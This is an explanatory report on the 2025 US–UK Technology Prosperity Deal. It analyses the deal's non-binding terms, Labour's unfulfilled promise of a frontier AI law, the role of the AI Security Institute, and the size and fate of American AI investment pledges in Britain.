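# The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal, American AI investment and British regulation of frontier AI

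## Britain's promised AI law and its plan for growth

The Technology Prosperity Deal is an agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom on artificial intelligence, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The two governments signed it on 18 September 2025, during President Donald Trump's state visit to Britain. It is a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what the governments intend to do but creates no legal obligations. American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it, most of it in data centres for AI. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) names Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave among the investors.

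Fifteen months before the deal was signed, Britain's Labour Party promised a law on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Labour won the July 2024 general election, but by early December 2026 its ministers had not introduced such a bill in Parliament. The law would probably have applied to some of the companies whose investment the government was seeking, since OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all develop advanced models.

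### Voluntary commitments and binding rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all of them come from companies in the United States or China. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to the American company Alphabet. A British law on frontier developers would therefore mainly affect foreign firms, especially American ones.

When Labour took office, these developers' dealings with the British government were largely voluntary. The previous Conservative government had asked existing regulators to police AI in their own sectors with the powers they already had. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, its policy also included voluntary safety commitments by leading developers, under which a government institute would test new frontier models before the public could use them. Breaking a voluntary commitment may embarrass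 a company but is not illegal, whereas a company that breaks binding rules can face a fine or a court order.

The Conservatives founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Its researchers look for dangerous capabilities in frontier models and for weaknesses in the models' safeguards. *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal* (Lentini and Adam, 2025), an analysis for the trade association BritishAmerican Business, notes that AISI and its American counterpart have worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on joint "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its vulnerabilities.

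AISI has expertise and, so far, good access, but it is not a regulator. It cannot force a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fine anyone. No British body has overall charge of AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators tackle particular harms from AI but none co-ordinates regulation as a whole.

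### What Labour promised in 2024

Labour published its manifesto on 13 June 2024, three weeks before the election. The party promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", Computer Weekly reported. It did not name the companies, as lawyers at Akin Gump pointed out in *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024).

The promise was already weaker by 17 July, when King Charles read out the new government's legislative programme at the opening of Parliament. In the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), ministers said they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The published text names an Employment Rights Bill in brackets after the promise on workers' rights, but it names no bill after the sentence on AI. The government announced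 more than 35 bills that day but, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024), no specific law on AI.

Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* points out that the official briefing notes did not say what the frontier AI bill would contain. The best evidence is what Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman and later the minister in charge, said before the election. In February 2024 he proposed a statutory code requiring AI companies to share information about their tests. He also wanted to put AISI on a statutory footing and make frontier developers release their safety data, according to the newsletter Transformer, which expected the law to resemble a formal version of the voluntary commitments. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* gives a similar reading,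 that Labour meant only to make companies follow the existing codes, not to disrupt them. Some of Kyle's earlier ideas in opposition were more demanding. He had spoken of making companies report their intention to train models above a certain capability, of independent oversight of safety testing, and of strict information security.

Even with those additions, the law would have been narrow. The European Union's AI Act applies well beyond frontier developers, to many of the businesses that sell or use AI, while Labour intended to regulate only a handful of companies. Those companies had already agreed to do much of what Labour wanted, so the main change for them would have been that these commitments became legally binding.

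### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Growth was the Starmer government's first priority, and AI soon became a large part of its plan to achieve it. Within days of the election, Kyle commissioned Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur and investor, to write a national AI strategy. The government published it on 13 January 2025 as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). The plan made 50 recommendations, and the government said it would take all of them forward, although its detailed response marked a few as only partly agreed.

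Several large economic estimates from different sources came with the plan. The UK government (2025) cited the International Monetary Fund in its announcement for the claim that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year. The best-known figure, £47 billion a year over a decade, was ministers' own estimate of what such a gain would be worth, as Raconteur reported. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* itself gives another figure, an extra £400 billion for the economy by 2030.

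These are estimates of what Britain might gain by *using* AI, in its offices and hospitals for instance. They do not measure the value of having data centres in Britain, since a British hospital can use a model that runs on computers abroad. Clifford accepted that the country did not need to own or operate all the computing power it would use. But he expected data centres in Britain to bring jobs and new businesses, revive former industrial sites, and give the country secure access to a resource on which its economy would increasingly depend. Engineers would also learn by building and running them.

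Clifford wanted the state to control a small stock of computing power for research and emergencies. Private companies would own most of the capacity on British soil, and Clifford called it "critical" to bring in private and international capital for it, partly because the government could not pay for the data centres itself. Clifford described Britain as "a medium-sized country with a tight fiscal situation", and the situation was getting tighter that January. Fortune (2025) reported weaker growth than expected, rising borrowing costs and a falling pound, any of which might push Starmer towards spending cuts or higher taxes.

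Data centres need land, planning permission and a great deal of electricity, and waiting for any of these can delay a project. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) proposed AI Growth Zones, areas where the government speeds up planning and power connections. The UK government's response to the plan named Culham in Oxfordshire, home of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first. A private partner would build a 100-megawatt data centre there and might later expand it to 500 megawatts. A year later, in an update on the plan, the government counted five zones and said it had met 38 of the 50 actions.

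The government's response put private investment in new data centres at more than £25 billion since July 2024. On the day the plan was published, two American companies, Vantage Data Centers and Kyndryl, and a British one, Nscale, committed a further £14 billion to AI in Britain and promised 13,250 jobs. All of these sums are pledges rather than money spent, but they show that Britain was counting on outside capital for its AI plans eight months before it signed the Technology Prosperity Deal.

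In the same plan, Clifford praised Britain's "pro-innovation" approach to regulation and wanted to preserve it. But Clifford also thought it essential to clarify quickly how the government would regulate frontier models, because clear rules gave businesses the confidence to invest. The government agreed. It undertook to consult on the promised law for the most powerful models, with spring 2025 as the date, and said it intended to make AISI a statutory body. It said the law was meant to protect the public from critical risks and to provide "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth".

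In January 2025 ministers were saying publicly that the frontier AI bill would help investment. Anyone who thinks the pursuit of investment later held the bill back has to show either what changed or that ministers never fully believed what they were saying.

### The trade deal, the tax and the online safety law

Britain also had a wider trade relationship with Washington to protect. On 8 May 2025 the two governments agreed the Economic Prosperity Deal, a framework for trade in goods. According to Lentini and Adam, it set a baseline American tariff of 10% on most British goods, on top of existing duties, with lower tariffs on British cars and aerospace products than Trump had earlier announced and more access for agricultural products. The two governments also recorded that they were discussing a technology partnership, which became the Technology Prosperity Deal four months later. The technology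 agreement depends on progress in the trade one, so a dispute about food or tariffs can delay co-operation on AI.

Two British measures that American officials dislike come up repeatedly in the negotiations. Neither is a law on frontier AI.

Since 2020, Britain has charged a 2% Digital Services Tax on the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from users in Britain. As Kirkwood explains, the tax applies only to companies with revenues above £500 million worldwide and £25 million from British users, so it falls heavily on large American companies such as Google and Amazon.

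The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services to protect users from illegal content, and children from harmful content. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces it and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act gives some idea of how binding rules on American technology companies work in practice and how the US government reacts to them.

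### Ministers and departments

Responsibility for AI changed hands twice between the 2024 election and the end of 2026. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak had created in 2023.

| Minister | Post | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Keir Starmer | Prime minister | July 2024 to July 2026 |
| Andy Burnham | Prime minister | From 20 July 2026 |
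| Peter Kyle | Technology secretary, at the head of DSIT | July 2024 to September 2025 |
| | Business and trade secretary | September 2025 to July 2026 |
| Liz Kendall | Technology secretary, at the head of DSIT | September 2025 to July 2026 |
| Jonathan Reynolds | Business and trade secretary | July 2024 to September 2025 |
| | Business, innovation, science and trade secretary | From 20 July 2026 |
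| Kanishka Narayan | Junior minister in DSIT | September 2025 to July 2026 |
| | Minister for artificial intelligence | From 20 July 2026 |

Kyle, who had promised a frontier AI bill, left DSIT on 5 September 2025, less than two weeks before Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal. His successor, Kendall, took over both the deal and the unfinished bill.

Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced Starmer as Labour leader and then as prime minister. *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade* (Lawless, 2026) attributes Starmer's fall to errors of judgment that lost him the confidence of his party and the public. In his first days in office, Burnham abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI and overall AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation joined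 business and trade under Reynolds, and online safety went to the culture department under Lisa Nandy. Kyle and Kendall left the government.

Narayan now works across two departments and attends cabinet but is not a full member. The UK government's page *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists AISI among the minister's duties in the Cabinet Office, and AI policy and AI Growth Zones among those in the business department. The same minister is therefore responsible for both testing the frontier companies' models and attracting data centres.

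Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, warned that Burnham's new arrangement might have spread responsibility for AI policy so thinly that nobody could take charge of it. The technology consultant Rachel Coldicutt told Ball to expect technology policy to become less prominent while the culture department worked on online safety and Reynolds sought foreign investment.

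Burnham inherited from Starmer a promise to regulate frontier AI companies and a plan for growth that needed investment from some of those companies and goodwill from the US government. Passing the law might lose Britain investment or start a dispute with Washington, and ministers would take the blame for either. Did Britain's reliance on American investment make Labour's promised law politically riskier?

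## What the agreement says and what it commits Britain to

The official text of the Technology Prosperity Deal, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, describes how the two governments "intend" to work together on AI, nuclear energy, quantum technology and supporting fields such as telecommunications and research security. The governments also agreed to promote "pro-innovation" AI policy, which some readers take to mean light regulation. The deal does not oblige Britain to change any existing law or to abandon its promised law on frontier AI.

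### The AI commitments

The AI part of the memorandum lists eight areas of co-operation, three of which concern scientific research. American and British science agencies intend to run joint programmes that apply AI to biotechnology, medicine and fusion energy. They also plan to give researchers computing time through existing public schemes in both countries and to work on automated laboratories. NASA and the UK Space Agency intend to develop AI models for space missions, including exploration of the Moon and Mars.

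Some of this work was already under way. Lentini and Adam, who count 27 commitments in the whole memorandum, point out that the two countries' main research funders agreed in 2023 to accept joint proposals, and that the space agencies had run missions together before. In their view, nobody could judge the value of the new research programmes until the governments published more detail.

The governments also intend to explore ways of building secure AI infrastructure together, and to train workers for an economy that uses more AI, but these clauses contain no targets.

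The clause on exports has a clearer commercial purpose. The two governments want to promote American and British AI abroad by offering "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". A foreign government or company could then buy everything it needs to run AI from the two countries and their allies instead of from China. Since American companies make most of the leading chips and models, they would probably gain more than British ones. Heidlage and Ngiow's *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments* describes exports of this kind as the Trump administration's core objective in the deals it signed with Japan and South Korea a month later.

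The last item on the AI list concerns AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to develop tests for advanced models together. Under the memorandum, they intend to improve methods of measuring what AI models can do, work on standards, study the capabilities of the most advanced models, and exchange staff.

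This is the part of the deal most relevant to the frontier AI bill, because a government that regulates powerful models needs reliable ways to test them. But the deal does not mention pre-release testing or any duty on developers to co-operate. AISI would still need a company's permission to examine its models.

The governments describe the institutes' shared mission as "secure AI innovation". The word "safety" does not appear in the AI part of the memorandum, although it does in the nuclear part. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership. In the text that Britain signed, the governments speak only of "advancing" it.

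### What legal force the memorandum has

The governments call themselves "Participants" and say what they "intend" to do, as is usual in documents that create no legal duties. They also state in Section III that the memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and does not commit either of them to spend money. The joint research programmes therefore need funding from budgets that each government sets separately.

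Section III also places all co-operation "within the framework of applicable national legislation and international obligations". A frontier AI law passed by Parliament would become part of that framework, so Britain would not break the agreement by passing it. Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) came to a similar view the day after the signing. It called the memorandum "relatively light on detail" and found no commitment by either government to change its laws or policies in specific ways. It also pointed out that the American companies' investment pledges were not part of the deal.

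Either government can end the memorandum by giving written notice. It then ends on a date the two agree or, if they cannot agree, 180 days after the notice arrives. A government that stopped co-operating before then would face no penalty.

Under the memorandum, the governments intend to set up a working group of ministers within six months to choose priorities and oversee the joint projects. They also intend to hold formal talks on progress within twelve months and every year after that. Lentini and Adam expected the ministers to meet by mid-March 2026, six months after the signing. But both periods run from the date the memorandum becomes operative, which depends on the trade deal.

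### The condition in Section III

Under Section III, the signed memorandum becomes operative only "alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal, the trade framework of May 2025. The governments did not define substantive progress, decide who would judge it, set a deadline for it or provide a way to settle disagreements about it.

Each government can therefore decide for itself whether the trade deal has advanced far enough. If American officials are unhappy with British rules on imported food, for example, they can argue that the trade deal has not made substantive progress and that the technology deal is not yet operative. The deadlines for the ministers' group and the annual talks then never start. Washington does not have to give notice or wait 180 days, because it is not leaving the deal. Nor has it broken its word, since Britain accepted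 the condition when it signed.

Britain could not go to a court or arbitrator, because the memorandum gives it no legal rights. British ministers would have to concede something on food or persuade the US government to drop its complaint before co-operation on AI could proceed.

Britain could use the condition too, for example if the United States were slow to lower a tariff. But the threat would probably carry less weight, because American AI companies lead the world with or without a research partnership with Britain, while the British government had presented the deal as an important part of its plan for growth.

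The agreement is non-binding, so either government could walk away from it even without Section III. Section III lets a government hold back the technology deal without rejecting it, and cite a reason that the other side accepted in advance. The US suspended the deal in December 2025, less than three months after signing it.

The companies' pledges are separate from the memorandum, so withholding it does not cancel them. Britain would directly lose the joint research, the ministers' meetings and some of the work planned between AISI and CAISI. Those losses are small compared with £31 billion of investment. The political damage might be greater, because Starmer's government announced the memorandum and the pledges together, and a setback to one could make the other look less secure.

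The condition may also give Washington an indirect way to object to British technology regulation. The memorandum does not mention the Digital Services Tax or the Online Safety Act. Britain signed without giving up either, but it got no assurance that the United States would stop opposing them. Lentini and Adam note that the Economic Prosperity Deal includes an intention to collaborate on digital trade. American officials could cite a British tax or law that falls heavily on American technology companies as evidence of poor progress on digital trade, and hold back the technology deal. They could treat a frontier AI law the same way.

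### How the deal compares with others

The United States signed similar technology deals with Japan on 28 October 2025 and with South Korea a day later. Sweden followed in May 2026 and Finland on 29 October 2026. All five deals, including Britain's, are non-binding, but they differ on AI policy and start dates.

| Partner | Wording on AI policy | When the deal becomes operative |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" | Alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal |
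| Japan | "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" | When both governments have signed |
| South Korea | "developing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" | On the last signature |
| Sweden | No such clause | On the last signature |
| Finland | None reported | On the last signature |

The "pro-innovation" clause was close to standard in the 2025 deals. The Japanese text, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), repeats the British phrase word for word and has a similar clause on exports of the full stack. Under the Japanese deal, the two governments also intend to compare their guidelines on AI "with the goal of harmonizing practices as applicable", whereas Britain did not agree to harmonise any AI rules. The Korean wording, quoted in Hoodline's *U.S. and South Korea Sign Groundbreaking MOU to Bolster Tech and AI* (2025),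 differs from the British by one verb.

Japan and South Korea also agreed to work with the United States on children's digital wellbeing. The British memorandum has nothing on the subject, which the Online Safety Act already covers in Britain.

The deals with Sweden and Finland came later, and both countries belong to the European Union, where the AI Act already applies. The Swedish text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2026), contains no promise on AI policy. It also makes co-operation subject to "current and future" EU laws, whereas the British text refers only to "applicable" legislation. This difference may reflect Sweden's EU membership rather than harder negotiating, since a member state cannot promise to set aside EU law. The wording still gives Sweden a ready answer if American officials complain about a new European rule.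 EconoTimes' *U.S. and Finland Set Technology Prosperity Deal With No Spending Pledge* (2026) describes plans to co-operate on AI and to export trusted technology to other countries. It reports no clause on AI policy, though a short news article could easily have left one out.

Two features are unique to the British deal. In the opening lines of the memorandum, the governments praise each other's "pro-innovation legal and regulatory regimes", and the Japanese and Swedish texts have no equivalent. More importantly, the British deal is the only one of the five that depends on progress in a separate trade agreement. The practical difference was visible by February 2026, when the British deal was already suspended. That month, South Korea and the United States agreed to set up a working group to carry out theirs, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal*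 (2026).

### Does "pro-innovation" rule out a frontier AI law?

The full clause commits the governments to "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and to supporting the adoption of AI technology led by the two countries. The memorandum defines neither "pro-innovation" nor "framework".

Some evidence suggests that Washington understood the phrase as a promise of light regulation. Lentini and Adam describe the Trump administration's AI policy as "light-touch" and "innovation-first", and think Britain had been moving towards more caution. They report that some members of BritishAmerican Business feared British policy might stifle innovation, and wanted it to differ from the EU's, especially where EU-style rules could cause friction with the United States. They saw the clause as an opportunity for the two countries to develop a "more lenient" approach while still considering risks. The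 Trump administration also treats these deals as a way to influence regulation abroad. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) said that the Asian deals would help "align regulatory and standards approaches". On this view, Britain could hardly sign the clause and then impose new legal duties on American frontier developers.

British governments had been using the phrase "pro-innovation" for years, and they did not mean an absence of rules. Sunak's government applied it in 2023 to its policy of relying on existing regulators, and Clifford's plan combined it with a call for clarity on frontier models. Starmer's ministers had presented their promised frontier AI law as good for growth, so by their own account such a law could be pro-innovation.

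The governments are more specific about what they want from regulators in the nuclear part of the memorandum than in the AI clause. In the nuclear part, they name the regulators and set targets for them, including reviews of reactor designs within two years and site licences within one. On fusion, they promise to develop "harmonized, responsible, pro-innovation policy and regulation". In the AI clause, they name no regulator or law, and they do not say that either country will avoid new legislation.

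American negotiators were also more specific about digital regulation with South Korea. The White House announced that it would work with Korean officials to reduce burdens on technology companies and app platforms, and to remove barriers to new ways of hosting data. Two weeks later the two countries published a trade statement that covered fees for using telecoms networks and rules for online platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Republic of Korea issued Joint Fact Sheet* (2025). The British memorandum contains nothing comparable.

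South Korea's experience also suggests that a country can accept the "pro-innovation" wording and still have a binding AI law. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. Washington agreed to the working group on the technology deal the following month. A new British law might provoke a stronger reaction, though, because South Korea's law already existed when the United States signed, and the Korean government said it would not impose fines for at least a year.

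A minister could therefore introduce a frontier AI law without breaking the agreement, but American officials could still quote the clause against the bill. The minister would then have to argue that binding rules for a handful of mostly American companies were good for innovation, to an administration that generally believes the opposite.

### How supporters, lawyers and critics judged the deal

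The technology industry welcomed the memorandum. *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), published by the British trade association techUK on the day of the signing, described it as "committing the two governments to deepen cooperation" and drew attention to the planned meetings of ministers. "Committing" is rather stronger than anything in Section III. Lentini and Adam called the deal a meaningful step and thought the regular meetings would help turn intentions into action.

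Lentini and Adam also thought much of the memorandum's language was too broad to help businesses plan, and noted that most of its commitments had no timetable or measurable target. They doubted how long those commitments would last, because the memorandum was not enforceable and resembled promises made under earlier American administrations. The two governments had apparently shared some implementation guides with each other, which Lentini and Adam wanted made public. They also asked for an agreement on moving data across borders and a reconsideration of the Digital Services Tax, neither of which is in the memorandum.

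Lawyers paid more attention to the effect on British regulation. In Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*, Sarah Cameron noted that the memorandum lacked the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*'s emphasis on regulation, safety and protecting citizens. Cameron thought Britain would have to encourage investment without compromising its existing AI principles, such as safety, transparency and accountability. A colleague, Cerys Wyn Davies, worried about copyright and data protection, but was reassured by Kendall's statement to the BBC that Britain had given AI companies no guarantees on copyright.

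Lawyers at Hogan Lovells expected the deal to influence the government without binding it. They predicted that British ministers and regulators would make a "conscious effort" to welcome investors, and that some projects might face less red tape. They also asked who would control the data centres and AI models that the British economy came to rely on, and whether anyone abroad could switch them off.

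Critics in the technology press were harsher. Computer Weekly's *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'* argues that politicians like memoranda of understanding because they can make important-sounding announcements without committing to much. It also accuses the government of selling out British talent to large technology companies. ITPro's *It's a strikingly unequal partnership* makes a related complaint in its headline but acknowledges significant benefits to British businesses. The article calls the deal a "$42 billion agreement", which treats the companies' pledges as if they were part of the memorandum.

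The two complaints in Computer Weekly are hard to reconcile if they concern only the text, because a document with no real commitments cannot by itself sell Britain out. If Britain did give American companies too much influence, it did so because it needed their investment or through unwritten political understandings between the governments.

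## What American firms pledged and what has been built

The companies announced most of their investments on 16 September 2025, two days before the governments signed the deal. Microsoft pledged more than two-thirds of the money. By December 2026, OpenAI had paused Stargate UK, a data centre project with the British company Nscale, and Microsoft had pulled out of a supercomputer that Nscale was to build in Essex. Neither company publicly blamed the promised frontier AI law, though OpenAI mentioned "regulation".

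### The September 2025 pledges

Most of the promises in the table below appear in the UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, and several companies published further details. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most of the computing for AI.

| Company | Sum | Period | What it promised | Announced before? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
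| Microsoft | $30bn (£22bn) | 2025 to 2028 | Cloud and AI infrastructure, including Britain's largest supercomputer, and the running costs of its British business | New total, but it covers existing data centres and staff | Left the supercomputer project in October 2026; no reported cut to the total |
| Google | £5bn | Two years | A data centre in Hertfordshire, plus research and engineering, including at Google DeepMind | New total, but the data centre was ready to open | Data centre opened in 2025; other spending unclear |
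| Nvidia and partners | Up to £11bn | To the end of 2026 | Up to 120,000 GPUs in British data centres | Followed a collaboration announced in June 2025 | Total installed unclear; two large projects stalled |
| OpenAI | None given | From early 2026 | To "explore" using up to 8,000 GPUs in Stargate UK, and perhaps 31,000 later | No | Paused in April 2026 |
| CoreWeave | £1.5bn | Not stated | AI data centre capacity, including a site in Scotland | New, but presented with £1bn from 2024 | Unclear |
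| Salesforce | $2bn (£1.4bn) | To 2030 | An AI hub with new research teams | Extended a $4bn pledge from 2023 | Unclear |
| Nscale (British) | £2bn for the Essex site | Chips due in early 2027 | A data centre at Loughton to house Microsoft's supercomputer | Nscale had also pledged money in January 2025 | No grid connection until the 2030s |

Most of the £11 billion that Nvidia pledged is other companies' money. NVIDIA (2025) said it would invest the sum with partners such as Nscale and CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for AI. ITPro's *UK to host largest European GPU cluster* reports that the total consists of chip orders and construction, which the partners are paying for. Nvidia makes the chips, so it stood to receive much of this money.

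OpenAI promised the least. It said in *Introducing Stargate UK* that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, meaning that it would consider buying computing time from Nscale's data centres. The British government called the same arrangement a "major deal" to deliver Stargate UK.

CoreWeave's earlier pledge shows how loosely companies and ministers can use the word "investment". In 2024 the company and the government announced £1 billion that was supposed to bring two new data centres to Britain. A later Guardian investigation, quoted in Briefly's *Missing money, shipped chips and a 350,000% profit*, found that no new ones had been built. It reported that much of the money in such pledges goes on Nvidia chips, which the investors place in British data centres and rent out, sometimes to American technology companies.

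The government did not explain how it reached £31 billion, but the new sums in its press release add up to about £31.4 billion. Besides the money from Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave and Salesforce, the total includes £500 million from the investment firm BlackRock, £39 million from Scale AI and just over £1 billion from AI Pathfinder. AI Pathfinder is British, so the American companies' share is probably nearer £30 billion.

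Nvidia's £11 billion does not seem to be part of the £31 billion, but adding the two figures together would count some projects twice. The GPUs for the Essex supercomputer, for example, were part of Microsoft's pledge, Nscale's building plans and Nvidia's target of 120,000 chips.

Much of the £31 billion was not pledged for construction. Salesforce's money is for its software business, and half of Microsoft's is for running costs. Capital spending on AI infrastructure, including chips, could not be much more than £19 billion even if Google spent its entire £5 billion on data centres. The actual figure is lower, because Google's pledge also covers research and engineering.

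### The £150 billion and £280 billion totals

The government announced two larger totals during Trump's visit. The UK government's *Record-breaking £150bn investment unveiled during US State Visit* puts American companies' new investment in all industries at £150 billion. That total includes the pledges by Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave and Salesforce, so adding the £31 billion for technology to it would count most of that money twice.

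The largest item by far is £90 billion from Blackstone, an American investment firm, over ten years. Blackstone had already pledged £10 billion for data centres at Blyth in Northumberland. The government left that £10 billion out of the £150 billion but included it when it announced a "£100 billion" pledge from the firm. Blackstone said it aimed to invest in assets worth more than £100 billion. An investment firm can do that by buying existing companies and buildings, without creating anything new.

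The £280 billion total combines investment in Britain with British companies' plans to invest in the United States and about £60 billion that the British government expected to spend with American companies over five years. British public bodies were already spending around £10 billion a year with American suppliers, so about £50 billion of that £60 billion would have continued existing spending.

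The job figures are also hard to compare. The government said the whole £150 billion package would create more than 7,600 jobs, while Google's £5 billion alone was supposed to create 8,250 jobs a year at British businesses. Google's figure probably includes work at suppliers and customers, while the government's seems to count mainly jobs at the investing companies.

### What Microsoft's £22 billion would buy

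Microsoft's pledge is the easiest to analyse because the company published a rough breakdown. It said it would spend $30 billion in Britain from 2025 to 2028, including $15 billion of capital spending on cloud and AI infrastructure. The rest was for "ongoing operations", including its existing British workforce of 6,000.

At the exchange rate the government used, each half is worth about £11 billion. British workers and suppliers receive some of the spending on running costs, but Microsoft had operated in Britain for four decades and would have gone on paying its staff even if there had been no state visit.

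The four years also began more than eight months before the announcement in mid-September 2025. At an even rate of spending, Microsoft would already have spent almost £4 billion of the £22 billion by then. Brad Smith, the company's president, said the sum covered "the data centers we have today and an expansion of them", in remarks quoted in Briefly's *Microsoft trumps Google with $30 billion investment in the UK*. In the same remarks, he contrasted Microsoft's "British pounds" with "empty tech promises".

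Microsoft has not published how much of the capital spending is for buildings and how much is for equipment. AI chips are expensive and Britain imports them, so the split strongly affects how much of the money is spent in Britain. The calculation below assumes, for illustration, that imported chips and other equipment take 60% of the capital budget.

| Part of the pledge | Over four years | Average per year |
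|---|---|---|
| Headline sum | £22bn | £5.5bn |
| Running costs | £11bn | £2.75bn |
| Capital spending | £11bn | £2.75bn |
| Imported chips and equipment, at 60% of capital spending | £6.6bn | £1.65bn |
| Construction and other capital spending in Britain | £4.4bn | £1.1bn |

On this assumption, a fifth of the headline sum pays for building work and other new capital spending in Britain. If imports took half the capital budget, £5.5 billion would be spent in Britain, and if they took 70%, £3.3 billion would be. Some of this spending might have happened anyway, since Microsoft had announced a $3.2 billion investment in British AI infrastructure two years earlier, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s $30 billion UK commitment*.

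Microsoft did not say how many new permanent jobs there would be, but other projects suggest that data centres employ few people once they are open. Nscale's £2 billion site at Loughton was expected to have 250 permanent jobs, or one for every £8 million. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), reports that the £10 billion campus at Blyth should directly create 400 full-time jobs on site. That is one for every £25 million. Construction employs more people, but those jobs are temporary.

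Ministers hoped the main benefit would be British companies using the computing power to become more productive, which a count of on-site jobs doesn't measure. But companies could also do this with computing power rented abroad.

### The pledges as a share of the economy

The pledges cover different periods, and some have no stated period. If companies spent the whole £31 billion evenly over four years, as Microsoft planned to do with its share, they would spend £7.75 billion a year, or about 0.26% of Britain's annual GDP of roughly £3 trillion.

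The annual share would be about 0.5% of GDP if the period were two years and 0.1% if it were ten. Excluding Microsoft's £11 billion of running costs leaves £20 billion, or about 0.17% of GDP a year over four years.

These percentages compare the pledges with the size of the economy. They do not show how much GDP would rise, because buying an imported chip does not directly add to GDP. Statisticians count the purchase as investment and then subtract the same amount as an import. The data centre can add to GDP later by selling computing time, although an American owner may send the profits back to the United States.

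A quarter of a percent is still noticeable in an economy that grows slowly, especially if the money goes to a few areas that need jobs. But the pledges were too small to decide whether Starmer's plan for growth succeeded. They probably mattered more politically than economically, because ministers had presented them as proof that international companies had confidence in Britain.

### OpenAI pauses Stargate UK

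Stargate is OpenAI's programme to build or rent enormous data centres, beginning in the United States. OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale planned the British version for several sites, including Cobalt Park in North Tyneside, part of the new AI Growth Zone in North East England. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the British project would speed up scientific breakthroughs, improve productivity and help the economy grow.

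OpenAI was supposed to start using the first Stargate UK GPUs by the end of March 2026, but on 9 April it said it was pausing the project. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would continue to explore the project and go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment in infrastructure, but it gave no date.

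OpenAI told ITPro that it was still hiring and expanding in Britain (*OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*). It also said it would keep its promises under a separate agreement with the government, signed in July 2025, to help public services adopt frontier AI.

Energy costs are a plausible reason. Clark and colleagues cite research by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, which found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. A 50-megawatt data centre running at full power all year uses 438 million kilowatt-hours, so every extra penny per kilowatt-hour adds about £4.4 million to its annual bill.

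But British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project. Computer Weekly described the company's concern as *rising* energy costs, which could explain why it changed its mind. Or OpenAI may have had less money to spare than its plans required. Bloomberg reported that the company was cutting back ambitious spending plans before selling shares to the public. That would give it an incentive to blame high British prices instead of its own finances. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* also suggested that wider uncertainties might lie behind the decision.

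"Regulation" is harder to interpret because OpenAI did not say in the quoted statement which rules it meant. Computer Weekly reported that OpenAI was particularly concerned about copyright, and The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) also named copyright rules for AI as the obstacle. AI companies want to know whether they can train models on books, music and other protected works without the owners' permission. Stricter copyright rules could make Britain less attractive for training models, but they would matter less to a data centre that only runs finished models.

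Quinn interpreted the "right conditions" more broadly in *OpenAI Pauses Plans for Stargate UK*, writing that they included government legislation on AI and linking the pause to uncertainty about Britain's unfinished regulatory framework. This could include the frontier AI bill. But "legislation" is Quinn's word, and the statement quoted by Bloomberg does not mention testing models, sharing safety data or any other duty that Labour had proposed for frontier developers.

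The public evidence therefore does not show that OpenAI paused Stargate UK because of a possible frontier AI law. OpenAI could have had such a law in mind, since "regulation" is broad enough to include one. The company may have found the vagueness useful, because ministers who wanted the project to resume would have to ask which rules it disliked.

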